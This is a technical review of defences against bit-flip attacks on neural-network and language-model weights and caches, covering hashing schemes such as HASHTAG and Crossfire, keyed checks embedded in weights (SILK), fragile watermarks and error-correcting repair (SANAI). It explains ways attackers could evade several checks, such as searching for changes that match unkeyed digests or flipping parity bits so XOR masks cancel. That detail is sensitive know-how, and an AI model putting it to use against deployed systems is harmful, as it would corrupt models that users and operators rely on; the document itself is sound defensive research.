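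| Model | Layers in the model | Average number of flips | Layers hashed | Storage | Hashing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.3 KB | 0.1 ms |
| ResNet20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.5 KB | 0.1 ms |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 0.3 KB | 1.3 ms |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 KB | 0.7 ms |
| ResNet34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 0.8 KB | 1.8 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 1.3 KB | 0.1 ms |

HASHTAG raised no false alarms, and hashing always took less than 1% of the model's inference time on a GPU. With three hashed layers instead of five, it detected 96.2% of the attacks on MobileNetV2.

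RADAR checks weights before the processor uses them, whereas HASHTAG computes its hashes during inference. To be fail-fast, a system using HASHTAG has to hold back each answer until the hashes match. HASHTAG itself only raises an alarm, and the user then has to reload the model.

### How often a short check misses a change

If a random change is equally likely to produce any of the 2^k possible values of a k-bit check, it passes with probability 2^−k. For HASHTAG's 8-bit hashes, this is 1 in 256. An attack that changes several weights in each of l hashed layers passes only if all l hashes match, with probability (1/256)^l. For two layers, that is 1 in 65,536. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give (1/256)^l as a lower bound on detection, but it is the probability of a miss, so the detection rate is 1 − (1/256)^l.

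Repeating the same check doesn't improve these odds, because the same altered weights always give the same hash. HASHTAG's users can improve them by changing the secret order from time to time and computing new reference hashes from a clean copy. An altered model then has a 1-in-256 chance of passing under each new order, and it goes undetected only if it passes every time.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can't predict the check. Anyone who knows the weights and an unkeyed scheme can compute the correct value and try different changes on their own computer until one matches. This takes about 256 attempts for an 8-bit check and about four billion for a 32-bit check, which is still practical. The attacker then makes only the change that passes, so the failed attempts never reach the real system.

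An attacker can get past a simple sum without a search, because opposite changes always cancel. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) describes a similar weakness in network messages. An attacker who couldn't read the messages got altered ones past the check about half the time by flipping one bit of the data and a matching bit of the checksum.

HASHTAG's bound therefore assumes that the attacker does not know the secret order and that the changes fall in the hashed layers. If all the changes fall in other layers, HASHTAG always misses them, however long the hashes are.

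### Checking every layer and locating the damage with Crossfire

Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, avoid the second assumption by hashing every layer. They worked on graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Crossfire first compares a 4-byte digest of each layer with a stored one. Only if a digest differs does it look for the damage:

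1. It adds up the weights in each row and each column of the layer and hashes every sum to 2 bytes.
2. It compares these hashes with stored ones. If row 3 and column 7 have changed, the altered weight is where they meet.
3. It restores that weight from a saved copy if it has one. Otherwise, it tries to undo the flip in the top bits or sets the weight to zero.
4. It hashes the whole layer again to see whether the repair restored the original exactly.

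The last step improves on RADAR, which can't verify that its repaired model equals the original. In 2,160 experiments with up to 55 flips, Crossfire and two competing defences all detected almost every attack. RADAR never restored the exact original. Crossfire did so in more than half of the cases with up to 25 flips from the standard attack, and in 41% of cases with 15 flips from an attack designed for graph networks.

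The row and column checks still rely on sums. If two weights change in different rows and columns, the affected rows and columns intersect at four weights, only two of which have changed. Four changes at the corners of a rectangle, alternately adding and subtracting the same amount, leave every row and column sum unchanged. The layer's digest would still reveal the change, but Crossfire couldn't locate the altered weights.

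Kummer and colleagues also tested shorter layer digests on random flips. One-byte digests missed between 0.22% and 0.66% of the changes, close to the 0.4% that the formula predicts. Digests of two or three bytes missed none, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because there were only about 3,000 trials for each length and the formula predicts one miss in 65,536 for two bytes. The experiment also gives little evidence about deliberate changes. Crossfire keeps its digests where the attacker can't alter them, but it doesn't describe a secret key for computing them, so an attacker who knows the weights could search for a change that gives the same 4-byte digest.

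### Attacks on the unprotected layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG hashes, but they tested it against the standard attack, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. The 100% detection rates therefore show that they predicted the standard attack's targets well, but don't show that HASHTAG would catch an attacker who knows the defence.

Later attacks on language models suggest that such an attacker could succeed. The *TFL* researchers repeated their attack on Qwen3-8B without touching its output layer, normally the easiest place to change an answer. The attack still worked:

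| Weight format | Flips with no layer protected | Flips with the output layer protected |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3 | 17 |
| 16-bit | 4 | 5 |

Protecting one layer made the attack much harder in the 8-bit model but had little effect in the 16-bit one. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) assumed a stronger defender, who knew exactly which bits the attack would target and made up to 100 of them impossible to flip. The attack flipped other bits instead and still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

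Guo and colleagues found 38 such bits in the 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B and 52 in a Llama model of similar size. Flipping any one of them could lower the model's exam score below the level of guessing. The bits were spread over different layers and kinds of weights, so a defender can't cover them all by hashing a few layers.

An operator could hash a different random selection of layers at each check. If an attacker has altered one of MobileNetV2's 53 layers and the software hashes five per check, it has about a 95% chance of hashing the altered layer within 30 checks. The attacker can then no longer rely on a layer that is never checked, but the model may give many wrong answers before the software reaches the altered one.

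Checking all the weights every time avoids this delay but takes more memory and time. With groups of 512 weights, RADAR's signatures for a model with eight billion weights would take about 3.9 MB, compared with 5.6 KB for ResNet-18. These signatures would have to fit in secure memory on the chip. *BitHydra* (2025) notes that detection methods of this kind often slow language models down considerably. Qi and colleagues designed SILK to check every weight with a secret key and to store the checks inside the weights.

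## Keyed checks stored inside weights, activations and caches in SILK

SILK stores most of its checks in the weights, so the processor receives each check along with the data it protects. But writing a check into the weights changes them, so the check no longer matches.

The five weights from the earlier example, 72, 101, 108, 108 and 111, have a SHA-256 digest that begins with 185f8db3. Its first five bits are 00011. Writing these into the lowest bits of the five weights turns 101 into 100 and the second 108 into 109. The new weights have a different digest, so a later check would fail although nobody had tampered with them. Writing in the new digest would change the weights again.

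One solution is to reserve certain bits for the check and leave them out when computing it. This works, but storing the check flips about half of the reserved bits, however important the weights they belong to. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so even its lowest bit matters. When Qi and colleagues tried fixed positions on the small language model TinyLlama, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 29.5%.

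### Reversible and fragile watermarks

In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020) solve the circular problem of storing a model's hash in the weights it covers by making the change to those weights reversible. The publisher hashes the original model and hides the hash in some of its weights. The user extracts the hash, restores the original weights exactly, hashes them and compares the two values.

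To hide the hash, the software takes two of the less important digits from each selected weight and treats them as a whole number. Suppose this gives 3, 5, 5, 6, 5 and 8, where 5 is the most common value. The software adds 1 to every number above 5, so that no 6s remain. Each 5 can now carry one bit, by staying 5 for a 0 or becoming 6 for a 1. Storing the bits 101 gives:

3, 5, 5, 6, 5, 8 → 3, 6, 5, 7, 6, 9

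The user reads the 6, 5 and 6 as 101, then subtracts 1 from every number above 5 to recover the original list.

Guan and colleagues restored all five of their image-recognition models without error. The marked versions' accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the originals'. Their security argument relies on the difficulty of finding two models with the same SHA-256 hash. It doesn't cover an attacker who can restore the original, alter it, and hide the altered model's hash in it.

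A fragile watermark is a hidden mark that breaks when someone changes the model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) contrasts it with the robust watermarks that companies use to prove ownership. *DeepiSign* (2021) and *NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) proposed fragile watermarks for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars.

In DeepiSign's successor, Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, hide a message followed by the message's own hash. The hash doesn't describe the weights, so hiding it causes no circular problem. The method instead relies on changes to the weights garbling the message. It uses the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which for two weights a and b gives:

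(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Changing either weight changes both results. The full version mixes as many as 2,048 weights at a time. The software writes the message into the low-order bits of about 1% of the results, then reverses the transform to get usable weights. A secret key determines which weights the software mixes and where it puts each bit.

The mark had no measurable effect on accuracy. A single batch of malicious retraining corrupted 48.9% of the hidden bits in a face-recognition model, well before the model had learned the trojan. In another test, zeroing the 512 weights leading to the "Stop" class of a traffic-sign model corrupted 4.34% of its hidden bits.

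SILK also detected changes to about one weight in 11 million, but the changes tested were random numbers with a typical size of 1 added to the weights, which is large for a weight. Changing one weight in a block of 2,048 moves each result by only about 1/45 of that change, and the software rounds the results before reading the bits. A small enough change could be lost in the rounding, whereas SHA-256 would detect it.

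Abuadbba and colleagues prefer a hidden mark to a separate signature because a signature can get lost and needs supporting infrastructure, such as certificate authorities. But users need the secret key to read the mark, so the vendor has to distribute the key and every user has to protect it. As with any keyed tag, the key also lets any user forge the mark.

Both methods read the mark from a complete model, so they suit checking a model before use but not checking each piece of data as the processor fetches it. *AttestLLM* (2025) gives every layer of a language model a mark that software can check separately. But those marks are robust to small changes, so they aren't suited to detecting a few flipped bits.

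### Separate tags and the wait before computing

SILK is a design for accelerators, chips built to run AI models. An accelerator has little memory of its own, so it keeps the model's weights in external memory. A language model uses nearly all of its weights to generate each new token, so the accelerator must read them repeatedly, and an attacker may change them between reads.

Designers usually protect external memory with separate keyed tags. The chip computes a tag from a block's data, address and version number, stores it in external memory, and recomputes it whenever it reads the block. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *SeDA* that an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes increases memory traffic by 12.5%. Some designs also use a tree of hashes to stop an attacker from restoring old data with its old tag, and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*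 (2026) notes that reading the tree takes more time.

Larger blocks need fewer tags but make the chip wait longer. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues) describes accelerators that verify each block before computing with it, so a chip that needs only part of a block still has to fetch all of it. In one of their examples, where two layers of a model divide the same data differently, this doubles the traffic.

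Xuan and colleagues combine the tags for a layer, or for the whole model, into one value that fits on the chip. This nearly eliminates the extra traffic. But the chip can check a tag for the whole model only after it has read the last weight, by which time it has done most of the computation.

The chip can also compute on data before checking it, provided the results stay on the chip until the check succeeds. *PoisonIvy* (Lehman, Hilton and Lee, 2016) developed this idea for ordinary processors. Its design marks everything that depends on unverified data and keeps it on the chip until the check succeeds. This includes the addresses of later memory requests, because an attacker watching the connection to memory could learn secrets from them. If a check fails, the machine halts. The average slowdown was 1.8%.

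SILK uses small checks inside the data to let the chip start computing early, and a longer tag to determine whether it may release the results.

### How SILK writes a check into 512 weights

For 4-bit weights, SILK works in units of 256 bytes, each holding 512 weights. The lowest bit of each weight is a cover bit, which SILK may flip to make room for the check. In unit j, z_j denotes the 512 cover bits and u_j denotes all the other bits. Thirty-two units make up a segment of 8 KiB.

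The software that prepares the model has a secret 128-bit key. It processes each segment with Ascon, a cryptographic algorithm that NIST standardised for small devices, and keeps a running state that depends on all the data it has absorbed so far:

1. It sets the state from the key and a header that identifies the segment and its format.
2. It absorbs u_j and the previous unit's cover bits, z_{j−1}, and produces a 36-bit target c_j.
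3. It chooses cover bits z_j that match the target.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next unit, absorbing z_j along with u_{j+1}.
5. After the last unit, it absorbs the remaining cover bits and the number of units, then produces a 128-bit tag for the segment.

The target c_j doesn't depend on the cover bits z_j, so the software can change them without changing the target. The cover bits are still protected, because they affect every later target and the final tag. Qi and colleagues call this delayed absorption.

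The cover bits match the target if they satisfy:

H_g z_j = c_j

H_g is a secret table of 0s and 1s with 36 rows and 512 columns. Each row selects some of the cover bits and gives 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A smaller table with two rows and six columns works the same way:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
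| Row 1 selects | yes | | yes | yes | | yes | |
| Row 2 selects | | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| Cover bits after rounding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| After flipping bit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| After flipping bits 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 01 |

If the target is 01, the software can flip either bit 3, which belongs to both rows, or bits 1 and 2. It picks whichever does less harm to the model. With 512 cover bits and a 36-bit target, there are at least 2^476 solutions. SILK limits its search to the 96 positions where a flip does the least harm.

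SILK makes these choices while it compresses the model to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common quantization method. GPTQ rounds some of the weights, then adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for the error. SILK treats its flips as additional rounding errors and estimates the harm done by a set of changes Δw as:

L(Δw) = Δwᵀ M Δw + 2γᵀ Δw

M describes how much error remains after later weights compensate, and γ accounts for errors from earlier rounding. On TinyLlama, choosing the flips that add the least error reduced the increase in perplexity from 29.5% to 0.45%, and letting later weights compensate reduced it to 0.07%.

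Embedding the checks takes about twice as long as GPTQ alone, and the company has to repeat this for every key. Qi and colleagues assume that each device has its own key, so two devices running the same model would have slightly different weights, and their files would have different SHA-256 digests. A publisher's signed manifest could be used to check the model before embedding, but it wouldn't match the finished copies.

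### Release, confirm and commit

When the accelerator reads a segment, a circuit called the guard repeats the calculation. It works out each target c_j from the data, applies H_g to the cover bits and compares the results. The data then pass through three gates:

| Gate | Condition for weights | What the chip may do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The unit's own check passes | Hold the unit in a buffer |
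| Confirm | The next N units also pass | Compute with the unit |
| Commit | The segment's 128-bit tag matches | Let results leave the chip |

The designer chooses N, which is 1 in the fastest version. The last units in a segment have too few units after them, so they wait for the segment's tag instead.

If an attacker flips a high-order bit in unit 10, the guard calculates a different c_10, which the stored cover bits match with a probability of 1 in 2^36. If the attacker flips cover bits instead, c_10 stays the same but the result of applying H_g usually changes. Flips that happen to cancel out would pass this check, but the guard absorbs the altered cover bits before checking unit 11, so it would then calculate a new and unpredictable c_11.

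Passing its own check is therefore not enough for a unit to be used in the chip's computation. SILK tends to choose flips that do little harm, and an attacker who knows how it chooses them can learn something about H_g. In the strongest attack Qi and colleagues tried, this information improved the odds of passing a unit's own check by up to 9 bits, a factor of 512. It doesn't help the attacker pass the next unit's check, because that unit's target depends on a part of Ascon's state that the attacker never sees.

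Computation can start before the guard has verified the whole segment because the results stay in an on-chip buffer. If the tag doesn't match, the chip discards the results, so no altered answer leaves the chip and nothing in external memory needs to be undone. SILK builds this step into the hardware, whereas HASHTAG leaves it to the surrounding system.

The chip also waits for confirmation before it uses a value from memory to decide what to read next. Otherwise, an attacker could use altered data to influence what the chip requests.

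### The chance that altered weights enter the computation

The guard counts failed checks and locks the key after F = 64 of them. For a check of ℓ bits and N further units, Qi and colleagues bound the probability that altered data ever pass the confirm gate:

P ≤ C(F + N, N) / (2^ℓ − F)^N + two smaller terms

C(F + N, N) is the number of ways to choose N items out of F + N. With 64 permitted failures and one further check, it is 65, and the main term becomes:

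65 / (2^36 − 64) ≈ 65 / 68.7 billion ≈ 2^−30

This is about one in a billion, compared with 1 in 256 for one of HASHTAG's 8-bit hashes.

Waiting for more units lowers the bound to about 2^−61 for N = 2 and 2^−124 for N = 4. At N = 4, an attacker would do better to guess the key on another computer, which the bound's smaller terms cover. Trying 2^64 keys gives a 2^−64 chance of finding a particular device's key.

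An attacker who passes the confirm gate only gets altered weights into the computation. To get an altered result off the chip, the attacker must also forge the 128-bit tag, and 64 attempts have about a 2^−122 chance of success.

These figures apply to one key. Someone who attacked a million devices with different keys would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting altered weights past the confirm gate on at least one, but the weights would still have to pass the 128-bit tag check. The figures also assume that Ascon behaves like an ideal random function. SILK uses Ascon's core scrambling step in a more general construction rather than in a mode that NIST standardised, so SILK's security depends on the analysis of that construction.

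### Activations and the KV cache

SILK also protects activations and the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The chip produces these numbers while it runs, so there is no time to search for the least harmful flips, and SILK uses spare codes instead.

A signed 8-bit integer has 256 possible codes, from −128 to 127. If the model uses only −127 to 127, the code −128 is free, and SILK uses it as a second zero. Each zero can then carry one bit. The chip stores the zero as 0 if the bit is 0 and as −128 if the bit is 1, and turns both back into 0 before computing. Some 4-bit formats already have two zeros, +0 and −0.

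Each 256-byte unit needs 32 check bits. If it doesn't contain enough zeros, SILK writes the remaining bits over the lowest bits of other numbers, at positions fixed in advance. For the KV cache, it uses positions where a small error matters least. In 8-bit caches, SILK stored 85.4% of the check bits this way because zeros were rare, compared with 1.9% in NVFP4, a 4-bit format.

The guard knows where the check bits are and leaves them out of the calculation, so a check never depends on its own bits. The guard confirms the numbers as soon as their own check passes, which limits the chance of accepting altered numbers to at most 2^−26. Before a result can leave the chip, five further checks must pass or the data must match a record on the chip.

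These records also stop an attacker from replacing a cache with an earlier version, because they include the number of units and a counter that changes when a new cache begins. In the tested design, 1,024 records fit in 44 KiB.

Serving software has lacked such protection. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) found no earlier proposal for checking cached values while a model runs. *BlockJack* (2026) describes an attack on the cache's index, the table that records which cached blocks belong to which request. An attacker who changes an entry can read another user's context or make that user's request read the attacker's data.

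Qi and colleagues modelled such a table as a 512-byte object with its own embedded checks. The chip can't fetch a cached block until it has confirmed the table entry that points to that block. With SILK's early confirmation, looking up the table added 0.41 percentage points to the running time, compared with 6.07 if the chip had to wait for the tag of an entire 8 KiB segment.

### Tampering tests and the quality of answers

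Qi and colleagues shortened the checks to between 4 and 8 bits so that some attacks would succeed, because a one-in-a-billion failure rate is too low to measure by trying attacks on the full system. The success rates agreed with their formula. They also tested six kinds of change, using at least 100,000 keys for each measurement. The changes passed a unit's own check about as often as random guesses would.

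The guard circuit was also tested by altering check bits and tags, restoring old data, moving data to the wrong place and using the wrong key. In the tested cases of altered weights, activations and caches, the chip wrote no output to external memory. These tests show that the circuit enforces the gates, but the figures for 36-bit checks come from the formula.

In the 4-bit models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the checks increased perplexity by less than 0.4% on average for each model. Scores on six other language tests changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. With 8-bit weights, perplexity rose by no more than 0.02%.

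The cache was a harder test because SILK has to overwrite so many low-order bits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues compared several ways of placing the checks in an 8-bit cache:

| Position of the check bits | Loss of accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SILK's spare codes and selected positions | 0.4 points |
| Lowest bits at regular intervals | 3.6 points |
| Lowest bits of the last numbers in each unit | 9.1 points |

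With 900 questions per model, SILK's loss was too small to distinguish from chance. In another test, the models had to find a passkey in up to 32,000 tokens of text. They succeeded in all 120 trials with SILK, but the 1.5-billion-weight model with fixed positions missed 3 of 20 passkeys at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Running time and chip area in simulation

To measure the benefit of embedding, Qi and colleagues compared SILK with designs that keep a separate 32-bit tag for every unit. These designs also have a 128-bit tag for every 32 units, as SILK does for weights. The table shows the results for one pass through all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, when the chip reads 4 bytes per clock cycle.

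| | SILK, N = 1 | Separate tags, 256-byte units | Separate tags, 512-byte units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data for 4-bit weights | 0.2% | 1.76% | 0.88% |
| Added running time | 0.41% | 1.95% | 1.19% |
| Bound on altered data entering the computation | 2^−30 | 2^−26 | 2^−26 |
| Area of the guard's logic, in thousands of square micrometres | 25.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 |

SILK is faster mainly because the chip doesn't have to fetch a tag for every unit. But separate tags added less than 2% overhead here, compared with 12.5% extra traffic for an 8-byte tag on every 64 bytes. Larger blocks had already removed most of the overhead, and SILK removes about 1.5 percentage points more.

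In exchange, the guard needs 28% more logic area than the version with separate 256-byte units, or about 13% more with the buffers included. It also uses about 50% more power. With ordinary DDR memory, moving less data more than makes up for the extra power. The product of energy and time, a common measure of efficiency, rises 28% to 69% less than it does with separate tags. The advantage is smaller with faster HBM2 memory, which uses less energy per bit.

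A designer who wants the strongest confirmation might prefer a single tag for each segment. Waiting for the segment's tag slowed the worst test case by 3.1%, compared with 4.6% for SILK with N = 4. But the segment design needs a 32 KiB buffer for each data stream, while SILK needs 2.5 KiB.

SILK also works best when the chip reads data in order, because the guard has to start from the beginning of a segment to check a unit in the middle. Reading a random 512-byte piece of the weights transferred 8.7 times as much data as the chip needed and took 5.3 times as long as it did with separate tags. This rarely matters for language models, which read nearly all their data in order.

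All these figures come from simulation. Qi and colleagues described the circuit in detail, simulated it in software and estimated its size with a research model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, but they didn't build a chip. At the guard's assumed 600 MHz, 4 bytes per cycle is 2.4 GB per second, while Sentry hashed weights at 89 GB per second on a workstation GPU. The simulations go up to 16 bytes per cycle, but that speed requires a faster Ascon circuit, and the researchers haven't yet confirmed that such a circuit can keep up. The design would need much more work before it could protect a large model in a data centre.

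### Attacks that SILK leaves out

SILK assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the chip, including memory and its connections, and can read, change, reorder or replay any data there. The chip, its keys and the software that embeds the checks have to be trustworthy. Qi and colleagues exclude four kinds of threat:

- **Malicious authorised models.** If a company embeds checks in a model that already has a backdoor, the guard accepts it every time.
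- **Physical attacks.** An electromagnetic pulse aimed at the chip could disturb the guard or the computation after the data have passed their checks.
- **Side channels.** An attacker might learn the key by measuring the chip's timing or power use, and could then embed valid checks in altered weights.
- **Denial of service.** An attacker who can flip bits can make the chip discard its results.

The limit of 64 failures makes denial of service easy. SILK detects a flipped bit but doesn't repair it, so the same unit fails each time the chip reads it. A language model reads its weights for every token, so one lasting flip could reach the limit within 64 attempts and lock the key. Errors that the memory corrects itself don't count. For any others, the operator has to stop the model and load a clean copy before the guard reaches its limit. SANAI, another 2026 design, also stores keyed information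 in the weights but uses it to repair them.

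## Repairing weights with SANAI and recomputing corrupted cache blocks

Most of the schemes described so far reject altered data and leave recovery to the operator. This keeps altered data from affecting the model's answers, but it also lets anyone who can flip a single bit stop the service.

*SGX-Bomb* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated such an attack on an Intel processor with a protected memory area called an enclave. If a check on this memory failed, the processor locked itself until someone switched the machine off and on again. Intel's design assumed that only someone with physical access could cause a failed check, but the researchers caused one with an ordinary program, run without administrator rights, that used Rowhammer to flip bits in its own enclave. The fastest attempt froze the whole machine in 283 seconds, which on a shared cloud server would have stopped every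 other customer's programs too. A random memory fault would have had the same effect, because the processor responded to accidental and deliberate flips in the same way.

The Linux feature dm-verity, which Modelwrap uses to check disk reads, lets the operator choose how the machine responds to a bad block. Normally, the block causes a read error. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the machine can also restart, halt, log the problem and use the altered block anyway, or try to repair the data. Restarting needs extra software to prevent an endless loop, since the bad block may still be on the disk. Using the altered block keeps the service running but gives up the protection.

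Repair is the more attractive option for weights. Cached data can also be recomputed, because the model produced them in the first place.

### How an error-correcting code works

A hash can reveal a change but doesn't contain enough information to undo it. An error-correcting code stores extra bits, called parity, that can be used to repair errors. The simplest code stores every bit three times, so 1 becomes 111. If one copy flips, giving 110, the decoder takes the majority and recovers the 1. If two copies flip, giving 100, it returns 0 without reporting an error.

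BCH codes, first published in 1959, need much less parity for the same protection. They add parity bits to a group of data bits to form a codeword. Any two valid codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 places, so after up to t flips the original codeword is still the closest one, and the decoder can find it.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use BCH codes to repair weights without using any extra memory. They protect the bits that matter most and store the parity in weights that matter least:

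1. The software flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy the model loses.
2. Starting with the most sensitive layer, it selects layers until they hold a chosen share of the model's weights, often 20%.
3. It takes the top three or four bits of each weight in these layers, because flips there change the weight most.
4. It shuffles the weights within each layer in an order set by a secret key, divides them into groups and computes the parity for each group.
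5. It scrambles the parity with the key and writes it into the low-order bits of the least sensitive layers, called carriers.

Software with the same key repairs the model by extracting the parity and decoding each group. The file stays the same size but, as with SILK, no longer matches the publisher's signed manifest.

In the strongest version, each group has 48 data bits and 88 parity bits, and the decoder can correct up to 12 errors. This much parity limits how many weights SANAI can protect. With three protected bits per weight, each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 parity bits, and each carrier weight has room for five. If ρ is the protected share of the model, the parity fits only if:

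5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ), which gives ρ ≤ 5/10.5 ≈ 48%

Rahaman and colleagues give 48% as the maximum for the whole scheme. With four protected bits per weight, which they used for language models, their formula gives only about 41%. Any parity that doesn't fit goes into the low-order bits of the protected layers.

Five bits is most of an 8-bit weight, so the carrier layers must tolerate large changes. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 95.06% both before and after the software added the parity.

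### A tolerance of 12% and a code that corrects 9.4%

When Rahaman and colleagues flipped 12% of the bits in ResNet-18's protected layers, the repaired model scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10. Without repair, accuracy had fallen to chance by the time 8% of the bits were flipped. At a 12% error rate, about 64% of 8-bit weights contain at least one flipped bit (1 − 0.88⁸ ≈ 0.64).

Rowhammer causes far fewer errors than this. The highest rate in *GPUThor*, 377,000 flips per gigabyte, affects less than 0.005% of the bits. Error rates of several percent are more relevant to chips that run at a very low voltage to save energy.

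The result seems to exceed what the code can do. SANAI's strong code comes from one with 127-bit codewords, and 12 corrections in 127 bits is only 9.4%. But in this test the errors hit only the protected layers, and the parity in the carriers stayed intact. Only the 48 data bits in each group could be wrong, so the relevant fraction is 12/48, or 25%. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance that a group has more than 12 errors is:

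P(failure) = Σ C(48, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁴⁸⁻ⁱ, for i from 13 to 48

This is about 3 in a million at a 6% error rate, 0.35% at 12% and 15% at 20%. In the tests, ResNet-18's accuracy had fallen to 44% when the error rate reached 20%.

Carriers are in the same kind of memory as the other layers, so there is no general reason for them to stay clean. Rahaman and colleagues therefore also flipped bits throughout the model:

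| Errors in all layers | Parity scattered by the key | Parity stored in order | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 12% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.8% |

The 89.3% is surprisingly high. At a 12% error rate, a 127-bit codeword contains 15 errors on average, and the same kind of calculation predicts that about three quarters of the codewords can't be repaired. The scattering, which Rahaman and colleagues credit for the result, shouldn't make much difference when the errors are already random. Someone should repeat this test before anyone relies on SANAI at such high error rates.

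Language models gave mixed results. With clean carriers, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity stayed at 7.72 up to a 6% error rate, and Llama-2-13B's hardly changed even at 8%, the highest rate tested. In a separate test on a multiple-choice exam, some parity had spilled over into the protected layers, where the errors could reach it, and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% error rate. Rahaman and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the spillover, which suggests that clean carriers matter a lot. The 12% figure comes from image-recognition models.

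### Scattering an attacker's flips

Progressive bit search, the standard attack also used against RADAR and HASHTAG, picks a few important bits to flip, and these are often close together. If neighbouring weights share a codeword, the flips can exceed that codeword's correction limit even when less than 12% of the whole model is damaged.

Rahaman and colleagues used the attack to flip 500 bits in ResNet-18. They protected 10% of the weights with a lighter code that corrects four errors in a group of 24 weights, and compared two ways of grouping the same flips:

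| | Neighbouring weights together | Weights shuffled with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Most errors in one codeword | 14 | 3 |
| Codewords beyond repair | 22 | 0 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 94.9% |

Shuffling works because an attacker without the key doesn't know which weights share a codeword. In the paper's example of a model with 1,000 codewords, an attacker who knows the groups can defeat one codeword with five well-placed flips, while an attacker who has to guess needs around 400.

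On language models, the strong code can also correct every error from an attack that flips only sign bits, the top bit of each weight. Each group contains 12 weights, so it has 12 sign bits, and the decoder can correct up to 12 errors per group. Flipping 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore had no effect after the repair. SANAI also undid an attack called SilentStriker, which keeps the model's text fluent while making its answers worse. SilentStriker had cut the same model's exam score from 70% to 37% with 160 flips.

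To get past the strong code, an attacker must put at least 13 errors in one group, which means flipping two protected bits in at least one weight. Even then, one damaged group usually does little harm. On Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker who knew the groups needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips had done to the unprotected model. When the attacker didn't have the key, even 1,300 errors did no lasting damage, because no shuffled group received more than three.

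SANAI can repair only the layers selected for protection. Ten bit flips in Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered its exam score from 71% to 27%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights with SANAI didn't help, because the selection didn't include the attacked layer. Protecting 30% included that layer and restored the score to 71%. The selection also depends on how the layers are ranked. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked Qwen2-0.5B's layers by the size of their weights, they missed a small layer that the attack targets, and ten bit flips ruined the model as if it had no protection. A ranking based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each weight affects the model's error, included that layer.

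### Repairs that produce the wrong weights

If a codeword has more errors than the decoder can correct, the damaged bits may fall within the correction range of a different valid codeword. The decoder then changes them to the wrong values and reports success, as in the example with 100.

A rough estimate of how often this happens comes from counting. For codewords of n bits with r parity bits, the share of badly damaged codewords that the decoder turns into wrong ones is about:

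[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t)] / 2ʳ

The top line counts the error patterns the decoder can correct, and the bottom line counts the possible results of the parity check. The estimate agrees fairly well with the two codes that Rahaman and colleagues measured:

| Code | Codeword length | Parity bits needed | Errors corrected | Estimated wrong repairs | Measured wrong repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
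| Hardware checker | 126 | 14 | 2 | 49% | 47% |
| Light software code | 127 | 28 | 4 | 4% | 3.1% |
| Strong software code | 127 | 77 | 12 | About 1 in 6 million | Not reported |

Wrong repairs are therefore a serious problem for the short hardware code but probably rare for the strong one. (SANAI stores 88 parity bits for the strong code, more than the 77 it needs.)

Rahaman and colleagues designed the hardware checker to inspect weights on their way from memory to the processor. It would add 0.41% to the area of their small test accelerator, and it detects any single flipped bit. A version that also made repairs would need a buffer as large as the weight file, and when there were more errors than it could repair, it would silently write wrong weights almost half the time. They therefore chose a checker that only raises a flag and leaves the repair to software. The flag doesn't hold back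 the weights or the results, so the surrounding system has to withhold the answer until the software has dealt with the problem.

The checker can also be deceived without knowing its secret, contrary to what Rahaman and colleagues write. It XORs each parity bit with a secret bit. If an attacker flips some weight bits together with the parity bits that should change as a result, the secret bits cancel out and the check passes. Anyone who knows the code can work out which bits to flip, and flipping five in one block can be enough. The altered 5G messages described earlier relied on the same weakness. SANAI's software code is less exposed because its key also hides which weights belong together.

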